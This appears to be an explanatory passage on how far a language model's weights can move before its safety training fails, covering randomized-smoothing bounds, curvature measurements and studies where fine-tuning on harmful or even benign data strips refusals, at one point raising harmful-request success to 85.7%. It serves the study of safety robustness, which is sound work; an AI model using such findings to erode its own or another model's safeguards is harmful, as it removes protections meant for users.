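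In a quadratic bowl, random directions give a weak lower bound on the shortest exit distance. No single curvature can exceed the sum of them all, so the shortest distance is at least the typical distance divided by √n, where n is the number of weights. For the model with a billion weights, the typical distance is 141, so the lower bound is 0.0045.

Chen and colleagues proved a bound of a similar kind that doesn't assume a quadratic loss. It applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight each time it runs. If the smoothed model is safe on a share p of requests, then after a weight change of length d it is still safe on a share of at least

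$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For Qwen2.5-7B they used σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guarantee then falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.004. The noise itself has a length of about 250, because it moves all 7 billion weights at once. Even the first step of fine-tuning with Adam, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, can move the weights by about 0.8. The bound holds for any kind of fine-tuning, but only over distances much shorter than fine-tuning normally covers.

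### What fine-tuning does

Chen and colleagues also compared real fine-tuning directions with random ones scaled to the same length. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to a later official version behaved much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, gave a direction with a narrower and sharper basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data gave a direction along which the model quickly lost its safety but kept its mathematics and coding abilities. How far a model can move safely therefore depends on the fine-tuning data.

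They argue that random noise should still do more damage than benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is supposed to improve a model. To test this, they added noise to the weights of a small language model (127 million parameters) during training, which made its basin larger. When they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, it lost less of its earlier ability than models trained by the other methods they tried. So training for resistance to random noise may reduce ordinary forgetting, but this experiment doesn't establish an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning.

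Springer and colleagues describe how fine-tuning can reach the steep directions even if it starts at right angles to them. For example, let x be a harmless direction and y a steep one, and suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. Gradient descent from (0, 0) first moves only along x, but the slope along y grows as x does. After a short time t, the weights have moved about t along x and t²/2 along y. If the curvature of the safety loss along y is 100, the safety loss rises by about 12.5t⁴, which is 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.02 nats at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time therefore makes the damage 16 times as large.

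Their theorem gives the same fourth-power growth early in training whenever the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards steep directions in this way. They did not measure this bending in real models because it takes too much computation. Instead, they fine-tuned two language models on seven datasets and calculated ΔᵀFΔ for the resulting weight updates. When they trained all the weights, ΔᵀFΔ was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety than for the harmless ones. One set of 100 chosen Alpaca examples was an exception, and the pattern was unclear for LoRA, a method that trains only low-rank changes to the weights. ΔᵀFΔ also increases with the length of the update, so larger updates may explain part of the difference.

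Low curvature at the original model can wrongly suggest that the model is robust, even when measured in the steepest direction. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the largest curvature in each layer using examples of refusals. Safety training reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. The largest curvature in part of the final layer also rose 11-fold, so the original measurement was soon out of date.

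Some of the initial flattening may come from how Guo and colleagues measured curvature. They used the gradient of the probability that a model gives to a refusal, and this gradient shrinks when that probability is already high. A low value can therefore reflect a high probability of refusal instead of resistance to change. Developers who want to know whether a model will stay safe after fine-tuning would learn more by fine-tuning copies of it on several realistic datasets and testing each copy. Random directions are better suited to checking whether a model tolerates errors that have no preferred direction, such as random faults in its stored weights.
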